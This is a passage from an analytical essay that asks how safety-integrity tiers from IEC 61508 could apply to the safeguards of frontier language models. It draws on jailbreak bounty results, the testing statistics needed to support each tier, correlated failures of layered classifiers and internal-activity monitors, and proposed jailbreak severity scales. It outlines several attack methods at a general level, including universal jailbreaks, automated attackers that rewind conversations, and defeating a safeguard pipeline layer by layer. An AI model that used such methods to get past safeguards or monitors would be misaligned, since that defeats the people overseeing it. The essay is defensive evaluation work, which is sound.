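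Updates can also make models easier to jailbreak. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) used an automated attacker and confirmed 620 harmful answers from Claude Fable 5 and 1,282 from its successor, Fable 5.1, with only half as many families of attack used on the newer model. These are counts rather than rates, so they don't show that Fable 5.1 was four times as easy to break. The study concludes that robustness can rise or fall between versions and differs across kinds of harm. FAR.AI searched for universal jailbreaks and found none in the latest Claude and GPT models it tested or in the versions before them. These findings are compatible, because a model can give many individual harmful answers even if no single technique unlocks most of a domain.

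Comparing benchmark results also requires care when the benchmark itself changes. For text systems, the average gap between attacked and plain prompts fell from 19.8 percentage points in MLCommons' earlier release to 7.57 in the 2026 version. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* warns against reading this drop as evidence of safer models, because the systems, prompts, attacks and graders all differed.

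The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* has the longest record of expert attacks, covering tests up to late 2025. The institute's team found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. The rise from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours comes from two tests, both on biological misuse. Part of the increase arose because the attacker only had to find and apply a publicly known weakness for the earlier system, but had to develop a new jailbreak for the later one.

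Two systems are too few to establish a trend, and the institute found large differences between developers even among recent models. It also found almost no relationship between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack (R² = 0.097, where 1 is a perfect fit). Developers' spending on safeguards seemed to matter much more, so a regulator couldn't assume that the next generation of models would be harder to break.

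Attackers also improve. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies said that his team had developed more sophisticated attacks each time the defenses improved. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the team later got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. The 7-hour test involved a different model and a different kind of harm, but the later result gives no sign that breaking a well-defended model had come to take weeks.

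Less has been documented about what happens after a patch. Anthropic's new classifier and FAR.AI's rebuilt jailbreaks suggest that a patch can reduce one technique's success rate to almost zero but have little effect on similar techniques.

### Rates, discoveries and repairs

Failures on plain requests in ordinary traffic occur at a rate stable enough for a developer to forecast, provided the developer measures it again after each update. The success rate of one fixed prompt tried repeatedly on one fixed model is also stable enough to forecast. A universal jailbreak is more like an error in the tank's trip level, which was set in the wrong units. The fault may cause no harm until someone discovers it, and afterwards the damage depends on how many people know about it and how soon somebody fixes it.

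Averaging the failure rate across quiet periods and periods when a jailbreak is circulating can give a misleading number. Suppose a model's safeguards normally fail on 0.1% of harmful requests, and 10% of those requests come from people who would use a universal jailbreak if they could find one online. After 57 quiet days, somebody posts one, and the failure rate rises to about 10% for the three days the developer takes to fix it. The average over the 60 days is 0.6%, which is six times the actual rate in the quiet period and about one-seventeenth of the rate in the last three days.

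The example also suggests that a developer should focus on shortening its repair time. Halving the repair time would lower the average failure rate from 0.6% to about 0.36%, while halving the ordinary failure rate would lower it only to 0.55%. For a model that people have already downloaded, the rate would stay at 10% or rise as word spread. A developer can measure its repair time from past incidents. The length of the quiet period, 57 days in this example, is much harder to predict because it depends on how many people are searching for jailbreaks and how good their tools are.

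## How much testing would a numerical tier need?

Suppose jailbreaks occur at a stable rate, as failures in ordinary traffic roughly do. A regulator who set a numerical target would still need to know how large a test must be to show that a model meets it. The number of demands is easy to calculate, but each one can take anything from a few seconds of computing to a week of expert work.

### From 30 demands to 30,000

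If safeguards fail on each demand with probability p, independently of the others, they survive n demands in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a claim with 95% confidence, a system that only just misses the target should have at most a 5% chance of getting through the test:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up from 2.996. For 99% confidence it becomes 4.6. (FAR.AI's lower bound of about $14,200 rests on the same rule.) Ladkin and Littlewood give the resulting figures for each SIL band:

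| Level | Demands without failure, 95% confidence | Demands without failure, 99% confidence | Hours without failure, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 30 | 46 | 300,000 |
| SIL 2 | 300 | 460 | 3 million |
| SIL 3 | 3,000 | 4,600 | 30 million |
| SIL 4 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 300 million |

A failure during the test doesn't rule out the claim, but it makes the test longer. With one failure, the tester needs about 4.7/p demands, or 470 for SIL 2, and with two failures, the tester needs about 6.3/p.

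A safeguard that meets the target can still easily fail the failure-free test. One that fails on average once in 200 demands is twice as good as SIL 2 requires, yet it would get through 300 demands without a failure only 22% of the time. One that fails once in 1,000 would pass 74% of the time. A developer therefore needs either a safeguard much better than the target or a longer test that allows a few failures.

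### What one demand costs

If a demand is a single request, a program can easily send 30,000 of them. Judging the answers is harder. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observed in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, and that doubts about the test equipment and the "oracle" had become more important as a result. The oracle is whatever determines whether each output was correct, and for a chatbot it is usually another language model.

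If the oracle misses 24% of failures at random, roughly the share that FAR.AI's graders missed, SIL 2 requires about 395 demands instead of 300. No number of demands is enough if the oracle always misses the same kind of failure.

Expert campaigns take far more work. At 40 hours each, the 30 campaigns for SIL 1 take 1,200 hours and the 300 for SIL 2 take 12,000, which is about six people working full time for a year. SIL 3 would need sixty people for a year. The campaigns must also be independent, so 300 attempts by ten experts who share techniques don't count as 300 demands.

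Automated attacks are a middle option, since a developer could run 300 of them much more cheaply than 300 expert campaigns. Before releasing Claude Fable 5, Anthropic ran attacks of up to 400 turns in which the attacking program could rewind the conversation whenever the safeguards blocked it. According to SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public*, 5.4% succeeded, compared with 56.6% against Claude Opus 4.8. But Anthropic cautioned that most of the tasks were simple, and the result applies only to attackers about as skilled as the program.

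For continuous operation, SIL 4 requires 300 million failure-free hours, or about 34,000 years. A chatbot with 100 million users who each spend an hour a day on it would accumulate that many user-hours in three days, but a limit of 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per user-hour would allow an average of one dangerous failure every day. A useful target has to count hours for the service as a whole, which accumulates only 24 a day.

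### The limits that aircraft software ran into

Aviation engineers faced this problem decades earlier. In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed to fail on at most one 10-hour flight in a billion (*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*). Its mean time between failures would be about 10 billion hours, so seeing one failure would take an average of over a million years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

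They also considered whether engineers could shorten testing by fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. In one experimental program, fixes had cut the chance of failure per input from 98% to less than 0.1%. By extrapolation, the engineers would have had to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would have taken about 340,000 years.

Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the test takes 16 days instead of a million years. A chatbot under attack receives inputs much faster. At 100 attempts an hour, SIL 1 on the hourly scale allows about one failure in 10 million attempts, so the test would need 30 million attempts without a failure. A developer could perhaps afford that many automated requests, but for single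 requests the safeguards' failure rate is a bigger obstacle than the cost of testing. At the 1.4% rate that Gray Swan measured for chemical misuse of GPT-6.2 Astra, about 420,000 of the 30 million attempts would succeed.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion from a different kind of statistics. They considered an observer with no initial opinion about a program who watches it run for a time t₀ without failing. The chance that it runs for a further time t is then:

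t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and a 10% chance of lasting another 9,000. To expect another billion hours without failure, the observer would need to have seen about a billion already, or to have started with very good reasons for confidence.

They also found that debugging has diminishing returns. By the 40th failure in one command and control system, the total testing time was 22 times the mean time to failure achieved. By the 130th, it was 70 times. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, leaving the rare ones to be found later. Red teams probably face the same problem with jailbreaks, at least until somebody thinks of a new kind of attack.

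None of this rules out modest targets. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini denied having set a fixed limit of around one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, which other writers had attributed to them. The failure rate that testers can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much testing they can afford. A SIL 2 claim about expert campaigns would be expensive, but it would require far less than a billion hours of testing.

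### What earlier evidence can add

A developer usually has some evidence about a new model before testing it. Suppose its last five models all met the target. If each model is an independent trial of the same method, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives the next one a chance of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of meeting the target after n successes in n trials, which is 86% for five models. They considered even this estimate optimistic, because new products differ from old ones in ways nobody knows how to measure.

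Conservative Bayesian inference is a more careful way to use such evidence. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains that the method considers every prior distribution (how likely each possible failure rate is judged to be before seeing the evidence) that fits what the assessor is willing to state, then uses the one that gives the most pessimistic result. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives worst-case probabilities that software will keep operating without failure.

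In a simple example, an assessor gives a probability θ that a safeguard has no faults at all and states no other opinion. The safeguard then survives n demands. In the worst case, all the remaining belief sits on a single failure probability x, and the chance of surviving another n demands is:

[θ + (1 − θ)(1 − x)²ⁿ] ÷ [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − x)ⁿ]

The worst-case failure probability per demand, x, is low enough for the safeguard to have survived so far but high enough to make a later failure a real risk. Suppose the safeguard has survived 300 demands. If the assessor's prior confidence that it never fails, θ, was 50%, the worst-case x is about 1 in 340, and the chance of surviving 300 more demands is 83%. If θ was 10%, that worst-case chance falls to 48%. If θ was zero, it can be arbitrarily close to zero, because the assessor has not ruled out a terrible safeguard that survived by extreme luck.

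The method is therefore more useful when there are good reasons to believe that the software is perfect. Engineers may have such reasons for a few lines of code that refuse payments above $1,000. For a classifier that judges text, even 10% confidence in perfection would be hard to defend, because the UK AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. The assessor could start from a weaker belief, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, but would need evidence for that too.

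### What red-team exercises can support

Some of the most detailed public results are for the Constitutional Classifiers that Anthropic trains on examples generated from a written list of allowed and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an offer of up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that would get a guarded model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours and submitted 113 reports. No reported jailbreak got the model to answer all ten questions in even half the detail that an unguarded model gave.

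If each participant counts as one demand, having no failures among 183 participants supports a claim that the probability of failure per demand is below 1.6%, which falls within SIL 1. The prototype had this result while refusing about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, so it wasn't a usable product.

One report that looked like a universal jailbreak depended on a bug that let through up to 128 more tokens (words or pieces of words) after the classifier had flagged the answer. Sharma and colleagues excluded it because the classifier had worked. Under IEC 61508 it would count as a failure, because a safety integrity level applies to the whole safety function. Including it raises the limit to 2.6%.

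In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a guarded model for a week. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a blog post about the work, reports 339 participants, over 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. Four participants did in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak. If the test had ended on day five, and at least 300 people had tried by then, the rule would have supported a SIL 2 claim per participant. Two days later, counting only the universal jailbreak as a failure, the upper limit was 1.4%, which is too high for SIL 2.

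The demo was easier than a real attack in some ways. Participants learned from an automated grader when they had succeeded, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, though it could update them in a real deployment.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) compared four later systems, with maximum rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it elicited answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers, and as universal if it did so for all eight.

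| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks found in the bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Production grade | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The production-grade system had the lowest rate, but a count of one vulnerability is weak evidence. At the last generation's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none.

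The unit matters even more here than the count. One failure in 198,000 queries gives an upper limit of 0.0024% per query, well inside the SIL 4 band. But most of those queries were steps towards an attack, not separate attacks. The red teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours, or about 43 campaigns of 40 hours each. One failure in 43 campaigns gives an upper limit of about 11%, which is too high for SIL 1.

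Counting only universal jailbreaks, and dividing the hours into 40-hour campaigns, the larger exercises support these claims:

| Exercise | Hours | Equivalent campaigns | Universal jailbreaks | 95% limit per campaign | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype classifiers | 4,720 | 118 | 0 | 2.5% | SIL 1 |
| Public demo | 3,700 | 93 | 1 | 5% | SIL 1 |
| Production-grade classifiers | 1,736 | 43 | 0 | 7% | SIL 1 |
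| Fable 5 public bounty | 1,000 | 25 | 0 | 12% | None |

The Fable 5 bounty, held before the June 2026 release, concerned cyberattacks. According to SC Media, it involved about 100,000 attempts and produced two jailbreaks, each of which worked only on particular tasks. A separate private bounty received 2,000 submissions and produced no jailbreaks. The UK AI Security Institute found a jailbreak for single requests within a few hours, but warned against using that time to compare models because it had tested under unusual constraints. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes breaking the cyber safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)", which fits the evidence better than an integrity level would.

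The campaign limits are probably too optimistic. Participants averaged about 26 hours each on the prototype and 11 in the demo, and two people who each give up after 20 hours are not the same test as one who continues for 40. The only universal jailbreak for the exchange classifier took 100 hours to find. Even if the true success rate were 2.5% per attacker, 100 determined attackers would have a 92% chance of at least one success.

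### Inputs that an attacker chooses

These limits also apply only to attackers like the ones who took part. Participants in the bounty for the two-stage cascade found no universal jailbreak in 569,000 queries. Experts outside the bounty then found some, though Cunningham and colleagues say this took substantial effort and automated tools. More queries from the same participants might never have revealed those jailbreaks.

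A sample chosen by the developer is even weaker evidence. Anthropic generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts and tested one guarded model on them, and 4.4% succeeded. Sharma and colleagues found that no single way of transforming the prompts got the model to answer all ten questions, which suggested that it was protected against universal jailbreaks. Participants in the public demo could try anything, and one found a method that worked on every question there.

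If one input in a million defeats a safeguard, a random test of 30,000 inputs will miss it 97% of the time, and the tester can correctly claim SIL 4 for inputs drawn that way. An attacker who finds that input can reuse it. Ladkin and Littlewood mention this danger in a footnote to their example of a hidden maintenance mode, saying that a malicious insider who knew how to switch it on could make the software fail almost continually.

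They also describe assessors who asked whether some moderately critical software depended on GPS signals. The developer assured them that the team had deliberately avoided this. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly. Years of failure-free operation with a good signal would not have revealed the fault.

The choice of questions affects the results too. For the prototype classifiers, more than 30 reports answered the easiest question, but only four answered the hardest. A developer could therefore improve its score by choosing hard questions, without changing the safeguards. Grading errors can also make safeguards look weaker than they are, since many of the highest-scoring reports exploited weaknesses in the grading and contained less useful help than their scores implied.

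A tester would do better to sample attackers and state their skills, tools, time and rewards. The tester might then claim that fewer than 10% of experienced red teamers succeed when given 40 hours and offered a $35,000 prize. A regulator would know what that figure meant, although it would not apply to a state laboratory.

### After an update

Strictly speaking, each update resets the count to zero. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that a bad fix can make software worse by any amount, and that the only apparent way to gain confidence in a fix is to run the software for a long time without failure. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.1 in September. Repeating a 12,000-hour test within three months would take about 23 full-time experts.

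How much evidence carries over depends on what changed:

| Change | What the developer needs to retest |
|---|---|
| New main model, same separate classifier | Whether the new model can give more dangerous help, or disguise it in ways the classifier misses |
| New main model, with a classifier that reads its internal activity | The classifier and the whole system |
| Retrained classifier | Resistance to old and new attacks, and refusals of harmless requests |
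| New rules about what to block | Everything the new rules affect, with new questions and grading |
| New serving software | The path from detection to blocking |

The production-grade system belongs in the second row because its first stage reads the internal activity of the model it protects. This design cut the compute needed to run it to about 3.5% of the last generation's, but it also means a new model needs a new first stage. An entirely separate classifier takes more compute to run but may need less retesting.

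Fable 5.1 is an example of the fourth row. According to Anthropic, it lets users search source code for vulnerabilities, which Fable 5 blocked. Some answers that counted as failures in June were acceptable in September, so the two versions' failure rates would not be directly comparable.

A developer can save some effort by testing first for serious damage. Suppose it has already shown that the old version meets SIL 2 and believes there is a 10% chance that the update lets at least one campaign in ten succeed. Thirty new campaigns without a failure, taking 1,200 hours, would lower that estimate to about 0.5%. A smaller fault that let 3% of campaigns succeed would also break the SIL 2 target, but this test would miss it about 40% of the time.

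## Do layered safeguards multiply protection?

If safeguards failed independently, developers could avoid much of the testing that a high tier would otherwise require. Thirty campaigns without a failure support the claim that one layer fails at most 10% of the time. Two such layers would both fail at most about 1% of the time, the SIL 2 threshold, and showing this would take 60 campaigns instead of 300. A third layer would lower the limit to 0.1%, with 90 campaigns instead of 3,000.

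*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula behind this reasoning, in which the chance that an attack succeeds is the product of the layers' miss rates, provided the layers fail independently. It also states that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". IEC 61508 does assign a modest value to a second element.

### One extra level, once

The standard's rule concerns systematic capability (SC), the grade for confidence that an element is free enough of design faults. Reeve (2014) explains in *Systematic Capability for Elements* that two elements of SC N may together count as SC N+1 if they are sufficiently independent and the function fails only when both fail. Adding more elements doesn't raise the grade further, so three SC 2 elements still make only SC 3. The chipmaker Microchip adds that developers may use an element this way only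 once, so they can't combine four SC 1 elements into two SC 2 pairs and then combine the pairs into SC 3.

The rule is more cautious than multiplication. If two independent layers each fail 1% of the time, both would fail together only 0.01% of the time. That is an improvement of two levels, but it counts as only one under the rule.

Developers have to justify the independence with an analysis of common-cause failures. Kenexis' *Systematic Safety Integrity*, a guide from a safety consultancy, quotes four approaches that the standard suggests for hardware:

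- Use different methods to achieve the same result.
- Use different types of equipment.
- Avoid shared parts or services, such as a power supply, whose failure could make every element fail dangerously.
- Avoid shared procedures for operation, maintenance and testing.

Two identical devices don't qualify for the extra level by default, and the guide expresses doubt that diversity alone makes systematic failures unlikely. Rausand's test for separate layers of protection is stricter. The analyst must demonstrate that a layer has no potential for common-cause failures with any other claimed layer, which would be hard to do for two safeguards that read the same text.

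### Common causes and the beta factor

A common-cause failure occurs when several components fail for the same reason. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem et al., 2015) distinguishes the root cause from the coupling factor that exposes several components to it. For example, if a technician calibrates all the level sensors on a tank wrongly, the root cause is the calibration mistake, and the coupling factor is that the same technician calibrates every sensor.

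The beta factor, β, is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause shared with other components. Hauge and colleagues reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six Norwegian oil and gas facilities and suggested values of 11% to 20%, depending on the equipment. An industry handbook had given 5% to 7%, so earlier calculations for redundant systems may have been too optimistic.

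Even a small beta factor matters a great deal. Two of the storage tank's trip systems, either of which can stop the inflow, have a PFD of about 0.000004 if they fail independently. With a beta factor of 12%, the suggested value for shutdown valves, the PFD is:

βλτ/2 + ((1 − β)λτ)²/3 ≈ 0.00021 + 0.000003 ≈ 0.00021

That is about 50 times worse, although the pair is still eight times better than one trip system alone. For two safeguards that each fail on a share p of attempts, the equivalent formula is:

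P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p at 10%, it gives these results, along with those for a third similar layer:

| Share of failures in common | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.1% |
| One tenth | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| Half | 5.3% | 5.0% |
| All | 10% | 10% |

If the layers share even a tenth of their failures, neither two nor three layers meet the SIL 2 threshold. Adding more layers of the same kind cannot bring the combined failure probability below βp, the shared fraction of failures times each layer's failure probability, which is 1% here.

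Part 6 of the IEC standard gives a method for estimating beta, but the method covers hardware-related failures and applies to language model safeguards only by analogy. It probably underestimates how often two safeguards fail together, because attackers deliberately look for inputs that defeat both.

### What the layers have in common

The usual safeguards on a hosted model look quite different from each other, but many of them depend on the same things:

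| Safeguard | What it goes by | What it may share with other layers |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The conversation | Training examples and the definition of harm |
| Input classifier | The user's request | Training examples, the definition of harm and sometimes the base model |
| Output classifier | The model's answer | The same, although it examines different text |
| Internal-signal monitor | Activity inside the main model | The main model, including its mistakes |
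| Account bans | A user's record over time | The classifiers that raise the alerts |
| Later review | Stored conversations | The alerts that select conversations for review |

A disguised request may still produce a plainly dangerous answer, so an output classifier can catch requests that an input classifier misses. But if the developer's written definition of harm omits a dangerous technique, every layer built from that definition may let it through, even if the layers use very different models.

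Account bans and later review are more independent than the other layers because they can use a user's history and human judgment. They lose much of that independence if they act only on classifier alerts, since they then miss any attack the classifiers miss. Reviewers could find some of those attacks by also reading a random sample of conversations or following up outside reports. By then the user already has the answer, so review mainly shortens the time to repair. An identity check is even more independent because it doesn't interpret the conversation at all.

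### Two judges that miss the same things

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured a case very close to the example with 10% failure rates. The test used 560 actions that an AI agent should not be allowed to take. Two language model judges each missed 10.5% of them. If their misses had been independent, both judges would have missed the same action 1.1% of the time, but this happened 5.2% of the time. The second judge caught almost 90% of the actions overall, but only about half of those the first had missed.

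A set of 174 handwritten rules that match patterns in an action's text was less accurate alone, missing 13.4%. But combined with one of those judges, it missed only 1.3%, about the rate expected if their errors were independent. By Yang's measure, two judges were equivalent to 1.2 to 1.6 independent layers, while the rules and one judge were equivalent to 1.8 to 2.1. Using judges from different companies had no clear advantage.

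A layer's own score can be a poor guide to how much protection it adds to a stack. Yang added another pack of rules, which cut the rule layer's misses by a fifth. The new rules added no protection to a stack of three judges, because the judges already caught the same actions.

These results don't show that simple rules would stop an attacker. Nobody adapted the actions to get past the safeguards, and someone who knew the rules could avoid them. The rules also missed 53% of the actions in one set, which covered areas, such as cloud systems, that the rules weren't written for. On data from another team, the pairs of rules and judges were only about midway between complete overlap and independence.

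Other studies also find that models make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' wrong answers on public leaderboards, and nearly all pairs chose the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. The overlap was greater for models from the same developer and for more accurate models, so using better classifiers may not make their errors more independent.

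Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of models judge the same factual claims. With one method of reading the models' internal activity, choosing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

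Some evidence favors mixing model families. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) tested seven models on 6,000 prompts. At least one model gave a harmful answer to 509 of the prompts, but all seven did so for only 18. Another 43 prompts defeated all three of Google's Gemma models and no others, so adding a model from a different family would have helped with those. The failures still overlapped heavily. If the models had failed independently at the same average rate of 3.7%, about 1,400 prompts would have defeated at least one model, and almost certainly none would have defeated all seven.

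### Reading the model's internal signals

A monitor that reads a model's internal signals doesn't rely on what the model writes, so it might seem more independent. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested 38 versions of such a monitor on 15 open models. They set each monitor to flag as many harmless prompts as the model refused, then compared how many harmful prompts the monitor flagged with how many the model refused.

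Monitors that read the model's activity just before it began its reply caught 44% of harmful prompts, while the model itself refused 32%. But these monitors largely tracked whether the model would refuse, so they were least useful for requests that the model showed no tendency to refuse. Monitors that read the activity at the end of the user's request were mostly independent of refusal, but they caught fewer harmful prompts. One published design did worse at that point than a simple classifier based on word frequencies.

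Mishra and colleagues also cite Karne (2026), who found that guard models and internal monitors flagged refused requests 1.1 to 6.4 times as often as answered ones. The answered requests most need a second layer. As with Yang's handwritten rules, a developer may have to accept lower accuracy to get a more independent layer.

### Taking one layer away

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small model from 2023, and attacked them with methods that adapted to the defenses. The attacks succeeded on about 2% of 100 harmful requests with all seven safeguards in place, and on 3% with only the guard model, a separate classifier that checks requests and answers. With the other six safeguards but no guard model, the attacks succeeded on 57%, so the guard model had provided nearly all the protection.

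Multiplication is also misleading for the six remaining safeguards. Individually, they let attacks succeed on 65% to 75% of requests. Multiplying the six rates gives 14%, about a quarter of the actual rate with all six combined. Part of the error is that the unprotected model already resisted 26% of the requests, and multiplication counts that resistance six times. Counting only the requests on which all six had failed when tested separately gave a more careful estimate of 47%, which was still too low.

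Much of the overlap came from some requests succeeding more easily than others, which a developer can't fix by choosing a different kind of classifier. It didn't necessarily come from similar technology, because no two safeguards' failures overlapped detectably more than those from two runs of the same attack on the unprotected model. A layer's strength also depended on the attack. The guard model let through 3% under one kind of attack and 19% under another.

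The full stack also refused 83% of a set of harmless requests written to resemble the harmful ones, while no single safeguard led to refusals of more than 39%. Newer models and better classifiers may do much better on both measures. Anthropic's bounties tested production-grade classifiers, but only as part of whole systems, so the results don't show how much each layer contributed.

### Earning credit for a second layer

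Two classifiers don't always give a system two chances to block an attack. In the two-stage cascade that Cunningham and colleagues tested for Anthropic, a lightweight first stage screens every exchange and sends only suspicious ones to a stronger second stage, so the second stage never examines attacks that the first misses. If each stage independently missed 10% of attacks, the cascade would miss 19%. The arrangement saves computing and reduces false alarms, as does requiring two tank trips to agree before a shutdown, but it justifies no extra credit for protection.

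Even two real layers may not multiply the attacker's work. Alotaibi and Ahmed cite McKenzie and colleagues (2026), who defeated a safeguard pipeline by breaking its stages in sequence. If one technique in 100 gets past each layer, an attacker who learns only whether the whole attempt worked would need about 10,000 tries on average to find a combination that beats both. If the system reveals which layer blocked the attempt, the attacker can solve the layers one at a time, in about 200 tries.

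A developer who wants credit for a second layer would first have to list what the layers share, including their training data, base models, definition of harm and sources of alerts. The developer would then have to measure how often the second layer fails when the first has already failed:

P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first has failed)

A red team could start with 30 different attacks that get past the first layer and run a full campaign from each, with both layers on. If none succeeded, the developer could claim with 95% confidence that the second layer fails in at most 10% of such cases. Together with 30 failure-free campaigns against the first layer, this would support a joint failure rate of roughly 1%. The total would still be 60 campaigns, but the developer would no longer have to assume that the layers fail independently. The 30 starting attacks would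 have to resemble those that real attackers would find, which is hard to ensure. If the second layer stopped only half of them, as the second judge did in Yang's test, it would only halve the risk, which is well short of a full level.

The developer should also attack the complete system, because layers can interact. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, notes that such tests can reveal weaknesses in combinations of safeguards that work correctly by themselves. Repeating the attack with the second layer switched off would show how much that layer contributes, and running harmless requests with and without it would show how much it interferes with legitimate use. An update to either layer can change the overlap, so the developer would have to measure it again before continuing to claim credit for the combined protection.

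## What a tiered rule for frontier models would contain

A tiered rule would have to state how strong a model's safeguards must be before release, and require stronger ones where the model could help cause worse harm. Most of the scales that developers and governments have proposed grade something else, such as jailbreaks already discovered or how dangerous the model would be without safeguards.

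An inspector who finds the storage tank's trip set in the wrong units can rate the fault as minor or critical and decide how quickly the plant must fix it. The rating helps the plant set its priorities, but the designers of the next plant can't learn from it that their trip may fail at most once in 500 demands. The rating also depends on an inspection, so a model with no reported jailbreaks may have excellent safeguards, or nobody may have looked for jailbreaks.

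### Grading a jailbreak that somebody has found

After the June 2026 suspension, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale so that developers and governments could describe jailbreaks in the same terms. Its levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. An evaluator scores the jailbreak on four axes:

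| Axis | What earns a high score |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | The output takes even experts well beyond the tools they already have |
| Breadth | The technique works on many targets, tasks or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning the technique into a working attack takes little effort or skill with language models |
| Discoverability | The technique is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

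If the capability gain is zero, the evaluator stops and rates the jailbreak CJS-0. Otherwise, the evaluator adds the four scores and converts the total to a level. The evaluator can then use discretion to raise the level, but never to lower it. Reasons to raise it include a weakness that the developer can't fix soon, or an output that is alarming by itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software.

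The one-way rule stops a developer from calculating a high level and then explaining it away, but the developer can still choose low scores to begin with. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave reports that developers listen to outside testers but contest how severe their findings are. He runs FAR.AI, which tests many frontier models before release, so he has seen many of these arguments from the tester's side.

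A jailbreak's level can also change overnight because its discoverability score can. The score is zero if the technique took months of specialist work or a trusted researcher is keeping it confidential, and rises to the maximum once somebody posts it.

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in common logging software. When the flaw became public in December 2021, a jailbreak that got a model to find it would have been serious, assuming that no other tool could. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the same jailbreak is CJS-0, although the model does the same thing in both cases.

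This moving baseline is sensible for deciding which report to handle first. It would make a poor release standard, because a model's grade would improve whenever a competitor released something equally dangerous. (It also suits Anthropic's side of the June dispute. Weaker models could reproduce what Amazon's researchers got, so that jailbreak would probably have scored close to zero.)

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed its own scale. Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that it grades jailbreaks on capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. Those criteria closely resemble Anthropic's first three axes, and ease of deployment may cover part of the fourth. Rival developers have more reason to accept a scale from their industry body than one from a competitor.

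Ferreira likens the Forum's scale to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* looks for lessons in CVSS and two related systems, EPSS and SSVC. EPSS estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw, and SSVC helps an organization decide what to do about it. Security teams need more than a severity score because the most severe flaw isn't always the one attackers use. But even together, the three systems don't certify that a product is secure enough to sell.

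A release standard based on severity scores, such as a ban on any model with an open jailbreak at CJS-3 or above, would reward developers who search less. Suppose a model has 20 such jailbreaks, and a 40-hour red-team campaign has a 2% chance of finding each one. A developer who runs one campaign has a 67% chance of finding none and being allowed to release the model, while a developer who runs 30 will almost certainly find at least one jailbreak. The regulator would also have to specify how hard somebody must search and with what skills, which is most of what a grade for the safeguards would specify.

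### Grading what the model can do

Developers' own policies use tiers too, but mostly for the model's abilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by an organization that evaluates frontier models, lists twelve developers with published policies. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) compares the cyber thresholds that six of its members used in January 2026. These five are roughly comparable:

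| Developer | Threshold | What the model can do |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Single threshold | Help a moderately skilled person discover new, high-value vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation |
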